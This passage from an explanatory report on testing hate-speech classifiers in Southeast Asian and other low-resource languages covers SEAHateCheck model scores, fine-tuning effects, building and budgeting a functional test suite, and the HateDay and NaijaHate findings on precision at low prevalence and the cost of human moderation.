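(The paper's text gives 0.83 for the template cases, and a total of 31,172 of them where the tables add up to 35,748.)

The model-written cases are probably worse than the score of 0.72 would indicate. According to the text, a high-quality case also had to test the intended function, but the average score for this was only 0.47 in Indonesian and 0.61 across the four languages. The Indonesian average is hard to reconcile with 72% of the Indonesian cases meeting every condition. A sentence meant to test negation is of little use if it contains no negation, even if it sounds natural and is correctly labelled.

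The annotators checked only 100 model-written cases per language, or 2% of the total. In Tagalog, their labels matched the intended ones about 80% of the time. If the unchecked cases are similar, even a classifier that agreed perfectly with the annotators would be scored wrong on about a fifth of the Tagalog cases.

This makes the model-written cases unsuitable for measuring a classifier as they stand, but they could be useful as drafts. If a team generates 1,000 cases and has three native speakers check each one, the checking costs $600 at the $0.20 per judgement assumed earlier. If half the cases pass, each usable one costs $1.20, and some will contain slang that nobody would have put in a template. A current model would probably produce fewer unusable cases, but native speakers would still have to check them all.

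### How well models did

The researchers tested 12 language models on the high-quality template cases from both Southeast Asian suites. The table shows F1 scores for seven of them without fine-tuning. The first two are commercial models, and the others are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Released | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
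| o3-mini | January 2025 | 89.01 | 82.59 | 80.21 | 87.63 | 85.96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 84.58 | 78.50 | 76.49 | 79.84 | 81.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 80.36 | 77.25 | 76.55 | 83.09 | 78.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 73.86 | 61.83 | 72.92 | 77.20 | 58.33 |
| SeaLLM 7B | July 2024 | 70.27 | 56.85 | 70.48 | 74.28 | 54.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 65.13 | 59.49 | 69.09 | 72.35 | 59.39 |
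| Pangea 7B | October 2024 | 68.29 | 53.76 | 57.08 | 73.94 | 56.83 |

The model o3-mini scored highest in every language. It is labelled "o3" in the paper's results tables, but the paper's list of models shows that it was o3-mini, a smaller model. Most of the open models did much worse in Tagalog and Tamil than in Vietnamese. Pangea's developers had not trained it on Tagalog, which helps to explain why its Tagalog score was the lowest in the table.

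The results tables list the measure only as F1, which makes the lower scores hard to interpret. As in Multilingual HateCheck, a classifier that flagged everything would score about 40 on macro F1 but about 80 on F1 for the hateful class.

As in the older suites, the models handled threats and profanity well and did worst on counter-speech. The researchers write that recent progress has made short texts like these trivial for language models, but that is hard to reconcile with scores in the 50s and 60s for Tagalog. The newest of the tested models is now almost two years old, so a team choosing a model today should run the suite on current ones.

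Fine-tuning had mixed effects. The researchers trained the nine open models on social media posts from existing datasets, using 10,000 posts for Singlish and up to 5,000 for each of the other languages. These are the nine models' average F1 scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Language | Before | After | Training posts that were hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 63.7 | 71.3 | 50% |
| Tamil | 66.1 | 72.4 | 50% |
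| Vietnamese | 76.3 | 82.1 | 50% |
| Singlish | 71.7 | 76.7 | 50% |
| Thai | 70.2 | 72.8 | 42% |
| Malay | 69.5 | 70.2 | 39% |
| Indonesian | 71.4 | 69.7 | 29% |
| Mandarin | 68.5 | 63.1 | 50% |

The researchers blame uneven training data for the poor results in Indonesian, and the table mostly supports this, since languages with fewer hateful posts gained less. Mandarin scores, however, fell by more than 5 points even though the training data was balanced. One likely reason is that the Mandarin tests include spelling tricks that may have been rare in the training posts.

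The effect of fine-tuning also differs widely between models, which averages don't show. In Indonesian, fine-tuning raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 6 points and lowered that of Mistral's open model Ministral 8B by 10. A team should therefore run the tests before and after fine-tuning, even when the score on held-out posts improves.

Ng and colleagues had found a wider gap with models from 2023 and earlier. Most of their fine-tuned models scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on held-out posts, but none was fine-tuned on Tamil hate-speech data. On the Tamil tests, the models labelled nearly everything harmless, so they caught an average of 5.8% of the hateful cases.

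### What English templates leave out

All 22 functions in the Southeast Asian suite come from HateCheck, so they partly reflect its British, American and German interviews, which Röttger and colleagues acknowledge were centred on the English-speaking world. Local experts in Southeast Asia chose the groups and checked that the sentences made sense, but their work doesn't show which functions local campaigners would have asked for without first seeing the English list.

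Code-mixing is the clearest omission. The translators kept most sentences in one language so that each case would test only one thing. The researchers leave mixing for future work, although they describe it as common online in the region and often used to evade filters. A classifier could therefore do well on all the Tagalog tests and still fail on Taglish, the mixture of Tagalog and English that many Filipinos write.

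The test suites contain few local insults. Only 40 of the 8,190 Indonesian cases include slurs, compared with 240 of 8,488 in Thai. Swearing also translates badly. Malay has no direct equivalent of the English F-word, so in one template the translators replaced it with an expression that means "die forever". The Malay sentence is hostile, but it is closer to a death wish than to swearing.

The researchers say that earlier suites miss hate in Thai proverbs, but none of their own 22 functions covers proverbs. The functions also don't test coded words, such as "snake", which Facebook users in Ethiopia called Meareg Amare. HateCheck deliberately excludes posts that need outside context, but a proverb can still have a clear label if every local reader understands it as an insult.

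The functions inherited from English are still useful. Classifiers have failed on counter-speech and negation in almost every language tested, and a new suite that left these out would miss some of the most harmful errors. It makes sense to keep most of the English functions and add five or six local ones.

### Building a suite for a new language

The existing suites needed few people. SEAHateCheck used two translators and three annotators per language, as well as local experts. Multilingual HateCheck used one expert writer and at least 12 annotators per language. For HateCheckHIn, two PhD students checked the researchers' cases and removed 43 that seemed unrealistic.

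1. Interview about a dozen people who deal with hate in the language, such as moderators, journalists and members of targeted groups. Ask which attacks they see, which ones outsiders miss, and which harmless posts platforms take down. Do this before showing them any existing list of functions.
2. Write a definition and choose the groups. National law is a reasonable starting point, but the interviewees should be able to add groups that it leaves out.
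3. Choose about 25 functions. Keep the English ones that make sense, then add local ones for code-mixing, coded words and insults that are harmless in another region, like *aboki*. Give every hateful function a harmless counterpart.
4. Have two native speakers from different regions write one sentence per function and discuss them with the interviewees. Only then should they write the rest. A language model can supply drafts, but the writers should start some functions from scratch so that English phrasing doesn't shape the whole suite.
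5. Fill the slots and read the results aloud. Remove any combination that is ungrammatical or absurd.
6. Have three people who wrote none of the cases label them under the written definition. They should come from both sides of the main local divisions. The Southeast Asian annotators were mostly students in their early twenties, who may not know older insults.
7. Review each disputed case with someone other than its writer, and publish all the labels. Keep about a tenth of the sentences private, so that the team can later check whether a model has learned the public ones.

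The budget below assumes 500 sentences, each used with eight groups, for a total of 4,000 cases. Interviewees, the interviewer and the writers earn $25 an hour, which is an invented rate, and annotators earn $0.20 per judgement.

| Staff | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One interviewer and 12 interviewees | Twelve one-hour interviews | $600 |
| Two writers | 100 hours in total, or 12 minutes per sentence | $2,500 |
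| Three annotators | 12,000 judgements | $2,400 |
| Total | | $5,500 |

The team could save $1,800 by having annotators check each sentence with only two of the eight groups. The annotators would then miss some odd combinations, like the Vietnamese sentence about dating children, so one of the writers should at least skim the other cases.

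## Measuring performance on a random sample of real posts

Functional tests show which kinds of post a classifier gets wrong, but not how often those kinds appear on a platform. To find out how well a classifier would perform in use, a team has to run it on a random sample of real posts. Scores on these samples are usually much lower than on other test sets, partly because hate speech is rare in them.

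### Why balanced test sets flatter a classifier

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of others. In a test set with 500 hateful posts and 500 others, it flags 450 hateful posts and 25 others, so its precision is 450/475, or about 95%.

Now suppose it runs on 100,000 real posts, of which 0.7% are hateful. It catches 630 of the 700 hateful posts and wrongly flags 4,965 of the 99,300 others. Its precision is 630/5,595, or 11%, although the classifier is exactly the same. In general:

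precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the prevalence, *t* is the recall and *f* is the share of other posts that the classifier wrongly flags.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Precision | F1, hateful class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 | 92.5% |
| 10% | 67% | 0.77 | 94.5% |
| 0.7% | 11% | 0.20 | 95.0% |
| 0.29% | 5% | 0.09 | 95.0% |

Accuracy is a particularly bad measure here because it rises as precision falls sharply. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) uses this relationship to predict how a classifier's precision will change with the mix of classes. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends plotting precision over a range of prevalences. Its example is a stricter classifier that detects only 60% of positive cases but wrongly flags 0.1% of negative ones. At a prevalence of 0.29%, that classifier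 would have a precision of 64%.

The formula assumes that *t* and *f* stay the same on real posts, and they probably won't. If a team found its test posts by searching for slurs, even the harmless ones contain slurs, so the classifier may wrongly flag ordinary posts less often than it did in the test. But it may also miss hate more often, since most real hate contains none of the search terms. The team can measure the net effect only by testing on a random sample.

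### What HateDay found

Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay from a record of all tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, about 375 million posts by 40 million users. They removed retweets, then randomly drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish). They drew another 20,000 each from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, where people tweet mainly in English. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets. Each sample contained between 31 and 430 hateful tweets (0.16% to 2.2%).

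The researchers then tested existing classifiers on these tweets, on academic datasets and on functional tests. The scores are average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over every type of model they tried.

| Test data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Functional tests | 87.2 |
| Academic datasets | 40 |
| Random tweets | 9.4 |

Using only the best model for each language, the average on random tweets was 23.1 for European languages and 9.3 for the others.

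A classifier that scores posts at random gets an average precision roughly equal to the percentage of posts that are hateful, which is about 70 on Multilingual HateCheck and at most 2.2 on HateDay. The classifiers therefore did much better than chance on random tweets, and the 87.2 on functional tests is less impressive than it looks because it is only about 17 points above chance.

NaijaHate shows the effect of the test set more directly. Tonneau and colleagues tested the same systems on random Nigerian tweets and on Nigerian tweets that various classifiers had scored as likely to be hateful.

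| System | High-scoring tweets, 50% hateful | Random tweets, 0.16% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50 | 0.16 |
| XLM-T, trained on American posts | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted without examples | 60.3 | 3.1 |
| DeBERTaV3, trained on NaijaHate | 85.3 | 29.7 |

A score of 60 is only 10 points above chance on the first set. The classifier trained on American posts could hardly separate hate from the rest. The high-scoring tweets are unusually difficult because at least one classifier had already misclassified the harmless ones. Training on local data still made a large difference on both sets.

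### Matching the targets or adding more data

Across the 12 HateDay samples, performance correlated with how closely the target groups in academic datasets matched the groups people actually attacked (r = 0.76). Its correlation with the amount of academic data was not statistically significant (r = −0.47). If most of a language's labelled hate is about immigrants but most of the real abuse is about women, a classifier may do badly even if it was trained on many posts. A team with money for 1,000 more labels might do better to label posts about a group that is underrepresented in existing datasets.

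This is plausible, but 12 points are very few. The standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.33 to 0.93 for the first correlation and −0.82 to 0.14 for the second. The second result makes a strong benefit from more data unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

The points are not independent either, since five of the samples are mostly in English and presumably share many datasets and classifiers. Counting those five as one would leave eight points, and with the same correlation of 0.76, the interval would run from 0.12 to 0.95.

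Small numbers of hateful tweets add more uncertainty. In a sample with 31 hateful tweets, each is about 3% of the total. The same tweets determine both the mix of targets and the classifier's score, so a few unusual ones could shift both. Average precision also rises with the prevalence of hate, which varied 14-fold between the samples and may explain part of the correlation.

The definition of hate speech matters too. Most of the German hate speech in HateDay was political, so a German dataset that excluded politics by design would match the targets in HateDay poorly, even if it covered every protected group well.

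NaijaHate provides better evidence that coverage matters. XLM-T did far better on random tweets after training on a broad mix of targets than after training only on hate against Fulani herdsmen. The two training datasets also differ in size and guidelines, so even this is not a clean test. A better one would be to train on equal numbers of posts from the same collection, vary only the mix of targets, and measure the results on a random sample.

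HateDay also covers a single day on one platform. The groups people attack can change within a week of an election or a riot, and a dataset that represented posts on Twitter in September 2022 may not represent posts on Facebook now.

### How common hate is, and how newer models do

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) took larger samples from the same day of tweets. They used 30,000 random tweets for each language and country, and another 15,000 chosen in proportion to early engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes), for a total of 540,000. They also narrowed the definition of hate to fit Twitter's policy at the time, which did not protect political groups.

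The table shows the random samples for the eight languages. Perspective API had the highest average precision in all eight. The last column, calculated from the others, is Perspective API's score divided by the score that random guessing would get.

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Prevalence | Average precision | Times better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 31 | 50 |
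| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 2 | 4 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 28 | 90 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 8 | 30 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 12 | 50 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 11 | 60 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 8 | 65 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 21 | 200 |

The average prevalence of hateful tweets is 0.29%. Someone who reads 200 tweets a day would see more than one hateful tweet a day in French, but about one every five days in Portuguese.

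Arabic and Indonesian have the same average precision, but hate is half as common in the Indonesian sample, so Perspective did about twice as well there relative to chance. Perspective failed most clearly on Turkish, which has by far the lowest average precision despite having the second-highest prevalence of hate. Higher prevalence should make a high score easier to get. The Portuguese figures are uncertain because they depend on 32 tweets, and the true prevalence could easily be anywhere from 0.08% to 0.15%.

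The study also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, by giving it a definition of hate speech and one tweet at a time. The model found most of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low. It answered only "hate" or "not hate", so moderators could not use its answers to rank the flagged tweets.

*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) found the same pattern on 868 items from a dataset of legally defined hate speech. With one ordinary prompt, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.34. When the researchers made it follow an explicit structure of rules, recall fell to 0.84 and precision rose to 0.83.

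The formula can convert these results into an estimate of precision on a platform. The reported accuracy implies that about 9% of the items were hateful, and that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 19% of the others with the ordinary prompt and 1.7% with the rules. If its error rates stayed the same at a prevalence of 0.29%, precision would be about 1.5% with the ordinary prompt and 13% with the rules. The rules help a great deal, but most flagged posts would still not be hateful.

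Most of the other classifiers tested on these tweets date from 2024 or earlier, and there appear to be no published HateDay results for models released in 2026. One obstacle to testing newer models is that the files released with the larger study contain tweet IDs but no text, and about 20% of the hateful tweets had already disappeared by February 2023.

Perspective API will run until the end of the month, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026, so a new project can't use the system that did best in all eight languages. A team that already has access could score its test posts before the service closes and keep the scores as a baseline.

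### What human review costs

A classifier with low precision can still be useful if it moves hateful posts to the front of a queue for human review. In HateDay, reviewers would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch most of the hateful ones, and in Turkish, reading that many would catch only 40% of them.

The larger study's figures imply roughly 4 million original Turkish tweets a day, so moderators would have to read 400,000 a day, and 60% of the hate would still stay up. If one person reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, the work would take 500 people, or 1,500 if three people read each tweet. At the $5.88 an hour that Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues assume for Turkish, three readers per tweet would cost about $26 million a year in wages.

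The researchers ran a similar simulation for all eight languages, with three readers per tweet. They compared the goal of finding 80% of hateful tweets with the goal of preventing 80% of the engagement with them. For the second goal, they ranked tweets by hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus early engagement.

| Goal | Moderators, all languages | Cost, all languages | Cost, English | Cost, German |
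|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 | 16.6% of revenue | 8.2% of revenue | $13.6 million |
| Prevent 80% of engagement | 21,665 | 7.9% of revenue | 1.3% of revenue | $20.7 million |

(Revenue is Twitter's $5.08 billion for 2021. With one reader per tweet, all of these figures would fall by two-thirds.)

Engagement is a cheaper goal because two-thirds of hateful tweets got no response in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% got 80% of the engagement. But about four-fifths of the saving is in English, and targeting engagement costs more in German. A platform working in other languages may not save as much.

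Engagement is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a threat sent as a reply may get no likes and still frighten the person who receives it.

Twitter had far too few moderators to meet either goal. The researchers estimate that timely review would have prevented 24.5% of engagement on average across six languages, using the moderator numbers Twitter reported in 2023 and assuming that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate. The estimate was close to zero for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Twitter had reported no moderator numbers for Indonesian or Turkish.

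Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. This is convincing for German, where $20.7 million is less than half the maximum fine under the German law in force at the time, but less so for Turkish and Arabic, where poor classifiers are a major reason review is so expensive. Better training data in those languages would reduce the number of reviewers needed, so fewer people would be exposed to abuse all day.

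The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they review. The study's annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.50, so real moderators would miss some.

### Testing on a small budget

At the $0.20 per judgement assumed earlier, having three people label each of 30,000 random posts costs $18,000. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, the sample would contain about 87 hateful posts, enough to measure a recall of 50% to within about 10 percentage points.

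Precision is much cheaper to measure, because the team only has to label posts the classifier flags. Labelling a random sample of 200 of these costs $120. If 30% are hateful, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way.

Recall is harder, because some hateful posts are among the many that the classifier scored low. One solution is to score a large random pool, label the top of the ranking in full and sample the rest more thinly. Each hateful post then counts for as many posts as it represents. Here is an invented example with a pool of 100,000:

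| Part of the ranking | Posts | Labelled | Hateful posts found | Each counts as | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Next 9% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Bottom 90% | 90,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 131 | – | 240 |

This costs $3,000. The estimated prevalence is 0.24%, and reading the top-scoring 1% of posts would catch an estimated half of the hate. That share is sensitive to the single hateful post found in the bottom row. It would be 57% if the annotators had found none there and 44% if they had found two. Any money left over should therefore go towards labelling more low-scoring posts.

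Annotators who read hundreds of harmless posts in a row may stop paying attention. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues hid four known examples in each batch of 2,500 tweets, two hateful and two containing scams or adult content. They sent back the whole batch if the annotator missed any of the four.

Drawing the random sample is the hardest part of this measurement in a low-resource language. HateDay relied on Twitter's language labels, which did not cover Hausa. NaijaHate sampled by users' stated location, which keeps code-mixed posts but leaves out people who don't say where they live. This method would also be an inefficient way to test a Hausa classifier, because only about 1% of the tweets it collected were in Hausa.
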